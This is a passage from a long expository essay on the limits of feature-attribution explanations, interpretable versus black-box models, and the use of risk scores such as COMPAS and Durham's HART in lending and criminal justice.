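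*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for any method that satisfies the efficiency axiom and, in a model without interactions, gives each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference case to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two cases.

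A reader's question about a model, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the case, can be treated as a statistical test. A reader who ignores the explanation and answers "falls" at random 30 per cent of the time will be right in 30 per cent of the falling cases and 70 per cent of the rising ones. These two rates add up to 100 per cent however often she answers "falls". A theorem shows that no rule for reading the explanation's scores can guarantee a higher total, provided the class of possible models includes many piecewise linear functions, as it does for ReLU networks of reasonable size.

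We can infer little about a typical model from a worst-case guarantee, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods can fail on average, in theory for a family of polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets. They criticise a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A feature can score zero and still change the output, as with the guarantor in the earlier loan example.

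Another approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. To learn whether a pay rise would help an applicant, the lender can enter the higher income and look at the new score. For tiny changes, the plain gradient is more reliable than SHAP because it doesn't depend on how the model treats cases very different from the applicant's.

Later work has looked for limits of attribution in simpler settings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how a feature can get a high score despite having no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose the income on a loan form is regular pay plus one-off bonuses, and only regular pay affects repayment.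 A good model subtracts the bonus from the income, so the bonus gets a negative weight. That weight correctly describes the model, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that bonuses make people default.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Because 24 considered scores from different methods incomparable, most compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

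The researchers turned these answers into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. The researchers tested six methods on four datasets and confirmed that disagreement is common. When they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

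Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Earlier, the short credit history of the applicant (1,1,0) got several scores, depending on the reference for SHAP and the weighting for LIME. Each score was an exact answer to a different question, so it makes little sense to ask which method is best before choosing a question.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for how much. This may spare engineers some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

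The same explanation method can also give different results for models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify heart recordings, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. Each map might be right about its own network, but a cardiologist could not use one map to learn which part of a heartbeat matters.

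### Harmless explanations for biased models

A dishonest lender can build a model that hides discrimination from LIME and SHAP. These tools run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant, such as the homeowners without a steady income described earlier. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents models that detect such cases. These models use a forbidden feature such as race to decide cases that look real, and an innocuous feature to decide the artificial ones. Because the explanation is based mostly on the artificial cases, it can give the innocuous feature as the reason for a racist decision.

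Others have since shown that people can manipulate counterfactuals and gradient-based explanations too. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against attacks on LIME and SHAP. But such a defence only makes the tools as informative as they are for an honest model, and the negative results that Günther and colleagues prove already apply to honest lenders.

### Changing the outcome or challenging the decision

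An applicant who is refused a loan may want recourse, which means finding out how to get a different decision next time, or she may want to contest the refusal by showing that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision was correct, while contesting starts from the possibility that it was not. The explanation "You would have got the loan with £2,000 more income" may help her with recourse, if the model behaves predictably near that income, but it gives her no obvious grounds for contesting the refusal.

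Even if the change is very small, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions does not give her grounds, as an example from Freiesleben and colleagues shows. Applicants in the example have a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is above 50 per cent. Its model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x from 0.5 up.

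| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that someone at 0.26 would have got a loan. She has found a mistake, but it is the approval at 0.26 rather than her own rejection. At 0.60, LIME would show the estimate falling as x rises, which is the wrong direction, yet every decision near that point is correct. Even when the reader's intuitions about lending are right, an explanation that conflicts with them shows only that the model is wrong somewhere nearby.

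They propose three kinds of evidence instead. One is an error in the applicant's record, such as a missed payment by someone with the same name. If correcting the error changes the decision, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model.

Another is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender's training process could have produced 100 models that the data support equally well, and 70 of them refuse her while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. This is a good argument for a second look, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the 30 that approve her may be the wrong ones.

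The last is evidence the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions by an ideal predictor. The theorem holds for a cut-off of 50 per cent, but not for every cut-off. Suppose a lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and everyone in a group has a 91 per cent chance. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 9 per cent. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 95 and 87 per cent. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 46 per cent of the whole group. The extra evidence can still save the lender money, since a default costs more than a lost customer, but a fuller file does not always protect a borrower from a mistaken refusal.

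### The case for explanations

The best defence of explanations is that they can show when a lender or employer has used a feature it must not use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." An applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model treats other people, because two runs of the model on inputs identical except for race are enough to show that race made the difference. The negative results about informativeness don't affect this argument, because it makes no claim about other cases. Freiesleben and colleagues don't refute it either, since they deliberately set aside ethical grounds for a complaint.

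The reply also depends on how much an explanation has to achieve. The paper requires only enough evidence to start a review of the decision, which can be weaker than the evidence needed to overturn it. By that standard, even evidence of an error "somewhere nearby" could sometimes be useful.

However, an employer that chooses which counterfactual to give can avoid the damaging ones. It could tell an applicant that another year's experience would have changed the decision, which may be equally true. A counterfactual for recourse should involve something the applicant can change, while one about discrimination usually involves something she cannot, so a single counterfactual rarely serves both purposes. Forbidden features can also matter only in combination, so changing race or gender alone might make no difference when changing both would. With ten such yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations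 to check. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate through her postcode, which a test that changes only race would miss.

The paper therefore proposes letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know what to look for. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy. For a simple clerical error, the paper recommends just showing people their records.

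Stewart (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Beyond Explanation* and looks for support in 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without it. Among those with access, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

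These figures cannot show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers may turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also coded every case alone, and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system. Claimants with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims, so the measure of access may partly reflect the strength of the case.

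In one of Stewart's hypothetical examples, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the cut-off is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to explain why the year should matter. This test only works if the model she queries is the one that rejected her. An employer could treat test queries differently from real applications, much as the models built by Slack and colleagues treat artificial cases differently from real ones. As safeguards, Stewart proposes compulsory logs, penalties, and unannounced tests in which regulators try changes that the employer has not prepared for.

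## Whether an interpretable model must be less accurate

An employer or lender that made its decisions with an interpretable model would not need a separate explanation, which might be uninformative or rigged. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate, but she calls it a myth that they must be.

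### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

Rudin starts from post-hoc explanations, by which she mostly means second models that imitate the original one. If an imitation matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. Any other imitation is sometimes wrong, and a borrower whose loan decision is explained this way cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. Even an imitation that closely matches the original's predictions can misrepresent how they were made. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether people will be arrested again. An imitation that uses race might reproduce most of its predictions, because race is correlated with both, but defendants would be wrongly told that the prediction was based on their race.

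This argument is convincing about imitations but proves less about other explanations. "We approve anyone with your income and payment record" can be exactly true of a 500-tree forest, but it can't replace the forest because it covers only some applicants. An exact replacement may also be harder to read than the original, like the merged tree for the 21-vote lender.

Rudin also argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, such as ages and incomes rather than pixels. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly. On such a project, a readable model can end up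 more accurate because people can find its mistakes.

However, a team could use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a complex one on the result. Even when a simple model predicts about as well as a complex one, the difference can matter. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. For a large lender, losing the rest could mean thousands of wrong decisions.

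The conclusion that high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model therefore holds only where one exists that is equally accurate. Where interpretable models are less accurate, high stakes are also a reason to prefer the more accurate model. Rudin's proposed rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

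A model can also be less accurate in use than in a test because staff may mistype the data. The COMPAS score for reoffending risk requires more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, independently of each other, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. But a single error probably matters less among 130 entries than among three.

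### Early evidence from recidivism and credit

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts arrest within two years. An algorithm called CORELS, by Elaine Angelino and co-authors, produced it from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
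4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can find the reason for a prediction from the list. For a 40-year-old with five prior offences, the number of offences is a sufficient reason, because the result would be the same at any age and for either sex. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

Dressel and Farid (2018) reached a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, using data on about 7,200 defendants from the same county. A linear model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

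These comparisons show that a secret and expensive score can be no better than a few lines of text, but they provide little evidence about complex machine learning. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would apparently count as interpretable if its owner published it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang et al., 2022) reports a better test, in which interpretable and black-box models were trained on data from Florida and Kentucky to predict six types of crime over two time spans. Several of the interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes and better than COMPAS.

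The main early evidence on credit scoring comes from a 2018 challenge run by the company FICO, using HELOC data. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model by her own team won the FICO Recognition Prize.

All this evidence is several years old and comes from problems where every method makes many mistakes. About a third of the Broward County predictions were wrong, so the models may be equally accurate only because nobody can predict arrests well from such records. Rudin and her colleagues have developed that observation into a theory of when simple models are likely to do well.

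### Why noise helps simple models

The theory concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind that are almost as accurate as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways, and Leo Breiman first applied it to models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class of models F and a tolerance θ as

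R = the models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ

Here "error" means error on the training data. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that falls in this set.

In the three-vote lender example, three yes-or-no features divide applicants into eight kinds. A model has to approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. Suppose all eight kinds are equally common, and most applicants with at least two yeses repay while most others default. A fixed share of each kind, called the noise, does the opposite. The table uses a tolerance of five percentage points.

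| | 10% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best model (the three-vote rule) | 10% | 40% |
| Extra error for each kind of applicant a model treats differently | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Models in the Rashomon set | 1 | 37 |
| Error of "approve anyone with a steady income" | 30% | 45% |

The income rule differs from the three-vote rule on two kinds of applicant, (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). It is 20 percentage points less accurate than the three-vote rule when there is little noise, but only five points less accurate when there is a lot, because 40 per cent of these applicants then do what the income rule predicted. With that much noise, the income rule is just inside the Rashomon set, as are the two other single-feature rules.

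Training data are also limited, which gives noise a second way to favour simple models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe it in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more between samples. On 100 loans, a true error rate of 10 per cent typically varies by 3 points either way, and a rate of 40 per cent by about 5.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
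3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, so they switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best one.

They prove the last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observe it on 19 datasets. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. But a shallower tree may still be too large to read, so the steps lead to simpler models that are not necessarily interpretable.

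A large Rashomon set also makes it more likely that at least one good model is simple. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 500 are simple. If 1 per cent of all the models are good and the simple ones are a random selection, the chance that at least one simple model is good is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If only ten models are good, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

Simple models are not a random selection, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call this version of their argument artificial. A more realistic version assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. A large enough Rashomon set then has to contain a simple model. However, the theorems about performance on new cases depend on a set that nobody can measure, because it is defined by errors on the whole population. *Interpretable Machine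 Learning* (2021) instead passes on the rule of thumb that if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well, a simple model may do so too.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

The same noise makes the choice of model somewhat arbitrary. In the example with 40 per cent noise, 29 of the 37 models refuse the applicant (1,0,0) and the other eight approve. The split is just as uneven for every other kind of applicant, including those with three yeses. Two of these models picked at random give different decisions for roughly a third of applicants.

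Models can also make the same decision for different reasons, each of which correctly explains its own model. The three-vote rule approves applicant (1,1,0) because of her income and payment record together. One single-feature rule approves her because of her income alone, and another because of her payment record alone.

Semenova and colleagues measure this with "pattern diversity", the average disagreement between the distinct sets of predictions that good models make. They find that it tends to increase with noise. The noisy conditions that favour Rudin's argument therefore also give a lender the most freedom to choose whom to refuse. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose a model they find interpretable. They could also choose one that treats groups more equally. A refused applicant may reasonably ask why the lender did not choose a model that would have approved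 her.

Black boxes have this problem too, since networks trained from different random starting points also differ in their predictions. A readable model at least makes the choice visible. But reading it shows only how this model led to her refusal, not why it should be used instead of an equally accurate one.

### Accuracy on tables in 2025 and 2026

Rudin compared interpretable models with boosted trees, random forests and the neural networks of 2018. The strongest models for tables are now foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many other tables, often synthetic ones. To assess a loan applicant, such a model takes the lender's records of past applicants and their outcomes as input, along with the new applicant's details, and predicts without further training. Its prediction for one person can therefore depend on the records of everyone in that table, which makes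 it harder to explain.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 entries on TabArena, a benchmark by Erickson and colleagues that now has 38 classification and 13 regression datasets. The table shows a selection of these entries. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) and APLR, which fits straight-line pieces, are additive models. For each entry, the last two columns show how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average.

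| Model | Kind | Elo rating | Best error lower by, classification | Best error lower by, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Combination of boosted models | 1,411 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,389 | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive | 1,220 | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| APLR, tuned | Additive | 1,144 | 25.0% | 18.6% |
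| Random forest, tuned | Ensemble of trees | 1,138 | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | Linear | 949 | 33.1% | 38.8% |

Elo ratings come from pairwise comparisons. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. By that formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on nearly three-quarters of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on almost all of them.

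The ratings do not show how large the wins are. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on some dataset, the average differences in the table would correspond to roughly 0.81 for CatBoost and 0.84 for Kumo-Tabular. Rudin's premise is therefore still fairly well supported when the comparison is with boosted trees, at least for classification, and the EBM has a higher rating than the random forest. The premise is much weaker when the comparison is with the best foundation models.

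Earlier comparisons found smaller or less consistent advantages for foundation models. *TabTune* (2025) found them typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found gains typically under one point on four datasets. One of the models it tested, TabICL, took up to 16 minutes to make a batch of predictions that boosted trees made in under half a second. But TabICL is now rated 1,303 on TabArena, more than 600 points below Kumo-Tabular.

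The theory must also account for this progress. Rudin suggests defining the Rashomon set as the models whose accuracy is close to that of boosted trees. If a lender instead compares its models with a foundation model three points more accurate than the boosted trees, a rule list within one point of the boosted trees no longer belongs to the set.

Averages over 51 datasets cannot show whether an interpretable model would be less accurate for a particular lender. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared EBMs with and without pair terms on six datasets. Pair terms cut the typical error in predicting hourly bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4, presumably because the busy hours differ between working days and weekends. For predicting income or diabetes, they raised the AUC by only 0.001 or 0.002. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on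 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers. For classification, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's measurable properties did not reliably predict which would do best, so a lender has to try several.

Models that count as interpretable may also be hard to read. Koike argues that the pair plots of EBMs and similar models are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check. Koike's alternative uses only smooth hills and valleys, each over at most two features. With 15 of these, its bicycle error was 66.0, between the errors of the two EBMs. Refaeli and colleagues proved that interactions can also make smallest sufficient reasons harder to find. A lender that adds interactions to match a black box's accuracy may therefore lose some of the benefit of a readable model.

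### The work of finding a readable model

Even if an accurate short model exists, finding it can be difficult. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. If there are 100 possible conditions, there are about a million ways to choose and order three of them, and about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten. Finding the best sparse tree, rule list or whole-number points table can be NP-hard, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr note, and for some kinds of model, no good approximation is available in polynomial time.

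CORELS avoids most of the search by proving that many lists cannot be the best. For example, all lists that start with the same two rules make the same mistakes on the people those rules cover. If those mistakes alone give a worse score than the best complete list found so far, the software can discard every list that starts that way. CORELS found a provably best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

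Faster methods choose one condition at a time and may miss the best combination. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. So when a tree or rule list does badly in a comparison, the cause may be a poor search rather than a limit of readable models. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. But a lender spends this extra time only when it trains a model, whereas finding exact reasons for a forest's decisions requires a new search for every applicant.

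### Images, speech and text

No interpretable model comes close to the accuracy of deep networks on images, speech or text. For example, a weighted count of words is easy to read and can sort spam from other email, but it cannot answer a question. The main obstacle is that the meaning of a single input can change from one example to the next. An income means the same thing on every loan form, but a given pixel may show a bird in one photograph and the sky in another, so a short rule about pixels is useless. Deep networks do well because their layers combine such inputs into useful internal features, but this layering also makes them hard to explain.

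Rudin argues that some interpretability is possible for images without losing accuracy. Her example is a network with a "prototype layer", which compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. To classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow, the network adds up weighted similarities between parts of the bird, such as its head and throat, and typical examples of those parts. The network uses these similarities to make its prediction, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But ordinary deep layers still turn the image into the numbers that the prototype layer compares, so a user can see which parts the network matched but not why it counted them as similar.

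## Reasons owed to defendants

Judges, parole boards and police forces use predictions of reoffending to help decide whom to imprison, release or prosecute. Someone who loses their liberty partly because of a prediction can use the reason for it to look for errors in the data, such as another person's arrest. They can also object if the prediction depended on something irrelevant or forbidden, such as race. Judges, too, need to know what a score already takes into account, so that they can weigh it against facts the model never received and avoid counting the same fact twice.

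People assessed by two well-documented tools faced different obstacles to getting an explanation. In the United States, the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret. In Durham, England, the police used a random forest so large that publishing it would have explained very little.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which scores people from one to ten for three risks: pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to six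 years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the case became the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check the score because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret.
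- He had a right to an individual sentence, but the score described a group of people with similar records.
- The score took his gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it pointed out that Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests, and that he could check these and dispute the resulting score. Checking the answers helps a defendant find a wrong entry, but not an error in how the score weights the entries. Loomis could not learn, for example, whether six arrests instead of 12 would have lowered his score.

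The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not individuals, but held that a judge may consider its scores along with other evidence. The state's own guidance gives an example of the problem. Someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

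The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court did not establish how gender affected the score, but it approved the use of gender because it held that this made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS assessment must carry these warnings:

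- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weights the factors and determines the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
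- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give judges reason to be cautious, but judges still can't tell from them whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

They also don't prevent double counting. The trial judge said COMPAS had only reinforced his view and he would have given Loomis the same sentence without it. But the Supreme Court noted, citing Northpointe's guide, that the scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. The score may have matched his view mainly because it reflected the same facts, and without the weights nobody could tell how much it added.

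Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked but got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which she called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

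COMPAS was hard to explain because it was secret, not because it was a deep network. Experts designed it by hand, as Rudin noted, and Abrahamson cites a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did just as well. But even a short formula is a black box if it is kept secret. *Rejoinder*, a reply to Northpointe in a debate about secret models, describes evidence that the company's guide may be wrong to indicate that the score depends linearly on age. Outside researchers had to study data to question this, but publishing the formula would have settled it.

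### One answer on a form

*Code of Silence* (2017), an article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler in Washington Monthly, describes how this secrecy affected a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez. He had spent 26 years in prison in New York State for taking part, at 16, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had not broken a prison rule for ten years, but in July 2016 the parole board refused to release him. One of its main concerns was his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

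Question 19 on the form asks whether the prisoner appears "to have notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could see that this answer was wrong, but not whether it affected his score. So he compared his form with those of other prisoners and found one whose answers differed from his only on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 when an evaluator changed only that answer from "yes" to "no".

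For that other prisoner, question 19 was a contrastive reason. It was also strong evidence about Rodríguez's score, but not proof, because the effect of one answer can depend on the others. The prison could have settled the matter by rescoring Rodríguez's form with that answer changed to "no", without revealing Northpointe's formula.

In The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Wexler writes that without knowing the weights, Rodríguez could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. In her longer account, however, he did convince the official responsible for his assessment. The official agreed in writing in September 2016 that the answer should change, but nobody produced a new score. So he needed both an explanation and someone with a duty to correct the mistake.

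Rodríguez returned to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the board granted him parole. One commissioner pointed out that he had been 16 at the time of the crime and was still young enough to rebuild his life. The board was still using a version called COMPAS Re-entry when Fordham Law News (2023) reported that the law professor Martha Rayner had criticised the tool's lack of transparency in the *Times Union*.

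### A forest of 509 trees

Durham Constabulary developed its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. It sorted people under arrest into three groups by the offences they were likely to commit within two years: high risk (a serious offence), moderate risk (only less serious offences) and low risk (no offence). Only people in the moderate group could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it.

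HART was a random forest trained on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. According to WIRED UK's *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, it made each forecast by counting 509 votes, one from each tree. It used 34 features. Oswald and Urwin explain in their 2017 *Written evidence* to Parliament that most of these features concerned past offending, and that the rest included age, gender, postcode and the number of police intelligence reports about the person, but not the reports' contents.

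The developers designed HART to overestimate risk, because they considered it most dangerous to give a low forecast to someone who then committed a serious offence. In a test on nearly 15,000 custody records from 2013, it made this error 108 times. It gave a high forecast 332 times to people whom the police did not arrest again within two years. Only about a third of those with a high forecast were later recorded for a serious offence. A suspect who lost the chance to join Checkpoint would have had good reason to want to know this figure.

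The table shows the votes for three men in that test.

| Person | High | Moderate | Low | Next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 24 with a violent record | 414 | 87 | 8 | Convicted of murder |
| Man of 22 with a record mainly of property offences | 248 | 242 | 19 | No arrests |
| Man of 32 with no record in Durham | 18 | 37 | 454 | Arrested for a serious offence |

Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) report in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that HART had more than 4.2 million decision points, which the police could publish but which would take a huge amount of time and effort to understand. Each tree had about 8,250 decision points on average. Even if the trees were perfectly balanced, a single case would pass through about 13 tests in each, or roughly 6,600 in all.

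Reading all of these tests would not give the 22-year-old man a reason for his forecast. The forecast would have been moderate if any four of the 248 trees that voted "high" had voted "moderate" instead. There are about 154 million ways to choose those four, so no particular tree was responsible. He would need a sufficient or contrastive reason based on the entries in his record.

Finding a sufficient reason could be difficult. The solvers that explained forests within seconds worked on 100 trees at most eight levels deep. A forest of that size has at most 25,500 tests, less than a hundredth as many as HART. But the police could easily have changed one entry at a time and run the model again, without publishing any trees. This would have shown the man, for example, whether he would have qualified for Checkpoint with a different postcode.

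Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that Durham police bought postcode profiles from Experian, with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". WIRED UK reported that the force planned to remove one of HART's two postcode features. HART's other inputs could be misleading too. In the 2013 test, HART counted a previous murder offence for one man because the police had once arrested him on suspicion of attempted murder, although they took no further action.

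HART used only Durham's own records, so it missed the 32-year-old man's drink-driving conviction and his caution for criminal damage in a domestic abuse case, both from outside Durham. An officer could have found these on national databases. To know when to check them, the officer needed a list of HART's sources but no explanation of its decision trees.

Fair Trials found that the police used HART to assess 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the force stopped using it earlier, in September 2020. Both report that the force said it stopped because constantly updating the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources.

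### A right to an interpretable model

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that defendants should have a right to interpretable AI in all criminal cases. They use "black box" both for models too complex to understand and for models whose workings someone conceals, so the term covers HART as well as COMPAS. They don't claim that courts and police should use AI, but they argue that if courts and police do, the government should have to justify any departure from the norm that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand it. Garrett and Rudin (2023) made a similar case for AI that analyses forensic evidence.

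Their argument depends partly on accuracy. As The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025) explains, they cite research showing that black boxes do not outperform simpler models in criminal justice. The studies of arrest predictions described earlier support this finding. If a black box is no more accurate, the government has little reason to override a defendant's interest in understanding the evidence. HART's deliberate caution would not have been a good reason to use one either, because developers can also make some errors count more than others when they train a short rule list or a points table.

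European law offers some protection, but less than Garrett and Rudin propose. The Regulatory Review mentions a directive that restricts the use of AI in criminal investigations and requires an assessment of the risks to people's rights. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about criminal activity, and neither law requires an interpretable model.

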